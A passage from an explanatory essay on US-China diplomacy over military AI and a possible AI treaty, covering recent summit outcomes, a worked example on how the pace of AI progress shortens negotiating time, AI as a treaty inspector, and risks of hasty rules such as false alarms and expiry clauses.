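The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than President Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA didn't find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry didn't mention military limits.

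Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It might require a person to confirm every strike, or it might only require one commander to approve an entire AI-planned campaign. Bessent added that the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

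The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, but press reports up to early December don't confirm that it took place. Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. A separate memorandum on preventing accidents between the two armed forces was progressing slowly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

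Ten weeks after the September announcement, the two countries had the beginnings of a hotline and a spoken promise about military AI. Neither limits how fast anyone develops AI. Bessent and He, who lead the AI dialogue, already meet regularly over trade, which helps but also exposes the dialogue to disputes over chips and minerals. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet before then, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

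### Whether AI could help rivals agree in time

Better AI might speed up diplomacy. An AI system that faithfully served its users could draft treaty language, look for trades that benefit both sides and help check compliance. This help would have to become good enough before the window closed, but the AI progress that improves it also shortens the window.

Suppose useful help is three years of ordinary AI progress away and the window closes after nine. A treaty takes four years to negotiate without AI, and the governments don't start until the help arrives. These numbers are invented, but they show how the pace of progress matters:

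| Pace of AI progress | Help arrives after | Window closes after | Time left to negotiate | How much AI must speed up the talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 years | 9 years | 6 years | Not at all |
| 2 times | 18 months | 4.5 years | 3 years | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 9 months | 2 years 3 months | 18 months | 2.7 times |
| 10 times | 4 months | 11 months | 7 months | 6.7 times |

AI help always arrives before the window closes, but that isn't enough when progress is fast. AI may also be unable to speed up some of the work, because legislatures have to vote and inspectors have to visit sites. If such work takes up one of the negotiation's four years, no amount of AI help can finish the negotiation in time once progress exceeds six times the ordinary pace. Governments do better if they begin without waiting for AI help. At twice the ordinary pace, they could finish without it in four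 years, six months before the window closes.

An optimist could answer that AI can already help, since current models can translate, summarise and draft. If so, foreign ministries mainly need to adopt these models, and companies need to give ministries access to their best ones instead of keeping them in-house. Developers could also work directly on tools for negotiation and inspection, which would bring the help forward by more than it would shorten the window.

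An AI loyal to its users would help its government find an honest compromise, but it would also help that government bluff, spy and look for loopholes. It would be just as loyal to the next government, so it couldn't guarantee that a rising state would keep its promises. It could be more useful as an inspector. If both sides let the same system read their confidential records and report only whether they complied, each could check the other's compliance without seeing its secrets. But both would first have to be sure that neither had tampered with the system, and that could take as long as negotiating ordinary inspections.

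### The case against haste

Rules that governments write in a hurry can last for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons since then, but the definition remains, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. An AI treaty from 2027 could give two countries lasting privileges, or set limits on training computation that better algorithms soon make useless.

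Haste can also concentrate power. Under Plan A, two governments would decide who may use most of the world's advanced chips. A leader who wanted to stay in office illegally could use that control against domestic opponents, and countries outside the deal would have little say. Plan A's openness about research would make some abuses easier to detect. But a body created in an emergency might get strong powers at once and public oversight only later, if at all.

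False alarms are likely too. Forecasts of when the automated coder will arrive have moved by years in both directions, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is uncertain enough that a trigger could go off by mistake. Requiring two independent measurements to agree would reduce false alarms but miss more real dangers. If each measurement has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, both give one only 1 percent of the time. But if each also has a 10 percent chance of missing a real danger, the trigger fails 19 percent of the time, because at least one measurement misses it. Governments could reduce both problems by using one measurement to call an urgent meeting and requiring two before they restrict anything.

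These objections apply mainly to binding rules. Governments can abandon a draft treaty, a hotline or a trained group of inspectors if the danger turns out to be distant, and lose little besides money. Preparing them could still create pressure to use them, and a public deadline that passed without incident would make the next warning less believable.

An expiry date is the usual protection against bad permanent rules. SALT I's limits on missiles, for example, ran for five years. In an AI takeoff, though, the date could fall when the leader had become strong enough to refuse a renewal. The treaty could instead continue unless both sides voted to end it, which would preserve its limits but also any mistakes in them. If the window is short, continuing by default is probably safer because there may be no second negotiation. Automatic expiry is much less risky if the window lasts decades, since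 the rivals can bargain again with better evidence.
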